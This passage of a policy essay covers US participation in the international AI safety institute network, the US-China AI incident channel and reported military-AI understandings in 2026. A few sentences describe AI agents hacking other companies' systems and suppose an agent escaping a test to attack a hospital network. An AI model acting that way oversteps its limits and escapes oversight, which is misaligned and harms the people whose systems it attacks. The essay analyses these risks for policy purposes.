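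The UK institute supports this account of American influence, and its view is better evidence than NIST's description of its own importance. When the network met in Seoul in July 2026, it had just completed its first best-practice document, which is aimed at outside organisations that test AI. According to the UK institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document builds on earlier publications, "most notably NIST AI 800-2".

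The document covers two problems that can make test results misleading. The first is comparability. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, an institute that allows one attempt will expect a score of 30%, while one that allows five and counts any success will expect about 83%. Neither has made a mistake, but someone comparing the scores could conclude that the model had improved. The second is capability elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools and settings that produce a model's best performance. Testers who do this badly may report that a dangerous model is harmless.

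American staff were less visible in other parts of the network's work. Members from Singapore, Canada and France also published three papers on the questions left open in February. The UK became the network's coordinator. In its account, NIST does not mention American participation in any of the network's joint tests. The center's best-documented joint tests since 2025, on Anthropic's safeguards and on Kimi K3, were with the UK institute alone. The two institutes had worked together before the network existed.

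The Canadian paper argued for as much transparency as possible, while withholding details such as hazardous test questions and new jailbreaks. By the time of the Seoul meeting, the White House had told the center to stop publishing its reports on advanced models. In February the center had joined a consensus that evaluators should explain their methods and make their main findings understandable to non-specialists. The halt did not clearly break that agreement, because the members had left open how much to share about concerning capabilities, but it made the center a poor example of the practices it had helped write.

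NIST also gave the center's participation a different purpose from the network's original one. The aims were now to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and NIST promised that the center would keep advocating for American interests. Even so, NIST wrote that CAISI had founded the network in November 2024, when the center was still called AISI. An administration that wanted nothing to do with the network would be unlikely to claim credit for it.

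### The American position in New Delhi

The network planned to meet again at the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, led an American delegation that included senior State and Commerce Department officials (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (official text, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

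Kratsios approved of the summits' move from "safety" to "action" and then "impact", but doubted the changes were "much more than cosmetic". He complained that too many international forums, including the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, still had an atmosphere of fear. He suspected, with regret, that international AI policy had continued much as before under new names, as supporters of the center had hoped its work would.

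He argued that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies, discourages competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He also argued that AI governance has to be local because people in different places have different needs. That is a good argument for many uses of AI. A health ministry in Kenya knows more than an international committee about what its clinics need. But the argument is weak for hacking, because someone in one country can use a model from a second to attack computers in a third. Shared work on testing also doesn't obviously shut out poorer countries. Kenya belongs to the network, and common methods should save it from inventing its own.

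Most of the speech promoted American exports. Kratsios offered other governments loans, technical volunteers and a programme to combine their own companies' products with American ones. MeriTalk reported that he also announced a NIST-led AI Agent Standards Initiative, meant to produce secure standards for agents and give the public confidence in them. So he rejected a focus on safety while giving NIST more work on AI security.

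He did not mention the 2026 International AI Safety Report or any joint summit declaration. His dislike of "speculative risks" suggests little enthusiasm for a report that covers loss of control, but the speech does not show whether the United States supported or rejected either document.

The United States could reject global governance without the center leaving the network. "Global governance" usually means an international body sets rules for countries or companies. The network can only recommend ways to test models, and each government decides what to do with the results. Kratsios and the center's staff could therefore attend the same summit without contradicting each other.

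### An incident channel with China

The September 2026 talks with China were expected to be the two countries' first dialogue on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the two sides kept US chip export controls out of the discussion.

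China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This arrangement gave AI risks the attention of a senior cabinet member who was already meeting his Chinese counterparts. It could also allow a quarrel over tariffs to interrupt the dialogue.

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed within days, and both governments put the results in writing. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists both. The White House also said that both leaders had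 agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

A channel could help if, for example, an American company's AI agent broke out of a test and attacked a Chinese hospital's network. Chinese officials would see an attack from American servers and might suspect the US government. A quick explanation from Washington, with technical details, could prevent retaliation and help the hospital stop the attack. Such an incident was plausible because OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had already hacked into other companies' systems. Bessent later said that part of the dialogue's purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

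When the US and China announced their incident channel, neither government defined an incident. The US had proposed alerts about incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Without an agreed threshold, either side could decide that an embarrassing accident did not qualify. The channel also depended on companies telling their own government about incidents in time, and American developers had no general federal duty to do so.

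Kratsios set a limit on the talks almost immediately, warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan, who quoted the warning, added that the United States had asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead.

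### Shenzhen, in writing and aloud

Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent described a more ambitious purpose for the talks. He said in prepared remarks in New York that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models, The Straits Times reported. That would bring the dialogue closer to the center's work, although American and Chinese testers would have reason to hold back their best methods.

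The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports two versions of it from him. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first is much stricter. A drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle without a human would break the first rule but probably not the second.

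The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention an agreement on military AI or quote either leader on the subject. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, which is compatible with what Bessent described but much less specific. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

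| Subject | In writing | Said by officials |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Both governments, September | Bessent expected Shenzhen to advance it |
| Incident channel | Both governments, September; no definition of an incident | Bessent described it as a direct channel for serious incidents |
| Sharing test methods | Not in the Chinese list of agreed outcomes | Bessent expected it |
| Human control of AI | Xi's appeal in the Chinese account, November | Bessent called for keeping "human judgment firmly in command" |
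| Humans in military decisions | Not in the Chinese account | Bessent reported an agreement, in two versions |

It is also unclear whether the November exchange promised in September took place as a separate session. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the leaders did discuss AI, but Xinhua's account does not mention a session of the dialogue. In writing, the two countries have agreed only to talk and to warn each other. The other promises depend on Bessent's account of a trip that he wanted people to see as a success.

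The rivalry continued throughout. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations rent. Bessent argued that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Such restrictions make cooperation harder but not insincere, and rivals need a way to report accidents more than allies do.

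### Cooperation without commitments

One reading of this record is that technical cooperation continued despite the rhetoric. The network's guidance is good evidence for this, because other governments adopted American work a year after Vance's speech in Paris. The joint tests with the UK institute, which lasted until at least July 2026, are also good evidence.

The other reading, also accurate, is that the United States kept its membership but avoided commitments. The network's guidance doesn't oblige the center to test or publish anything, and the written agreement with China lets each side decide what to report. This reading also applies to the Biden years, because the network began as a group of technical offices. By staying in the network on these terms, the Trump administration didn't withdraw from any binding international duty on frontier models.

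The United States gave up its ambition to build on this early technical cooperation. In 2024 American officials presented it as the beginning of a shared effort to make AI safe. By 2026 Kratsios was telling other governments that such efforts must never become global governance, and the center was taking part in the network to promote American interests and standards. Cooperation on testing can survive that change, but it is unlikely to grow into common limits on dangerous models while the administration rejects such limits in principle.

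The repudiation view therefore wrongly predicted that American staff would leave. The continuity view correctly describes the shared work on test methods, and the narrowing view best explains why the administration helped an ally test a Chinese model's hacking abilities while resisting wider rules. The channel with China only partly fits the narrowing view, because an AI agent escaping its developer's control could justify using the channel as much as an attack by a hostile state could.
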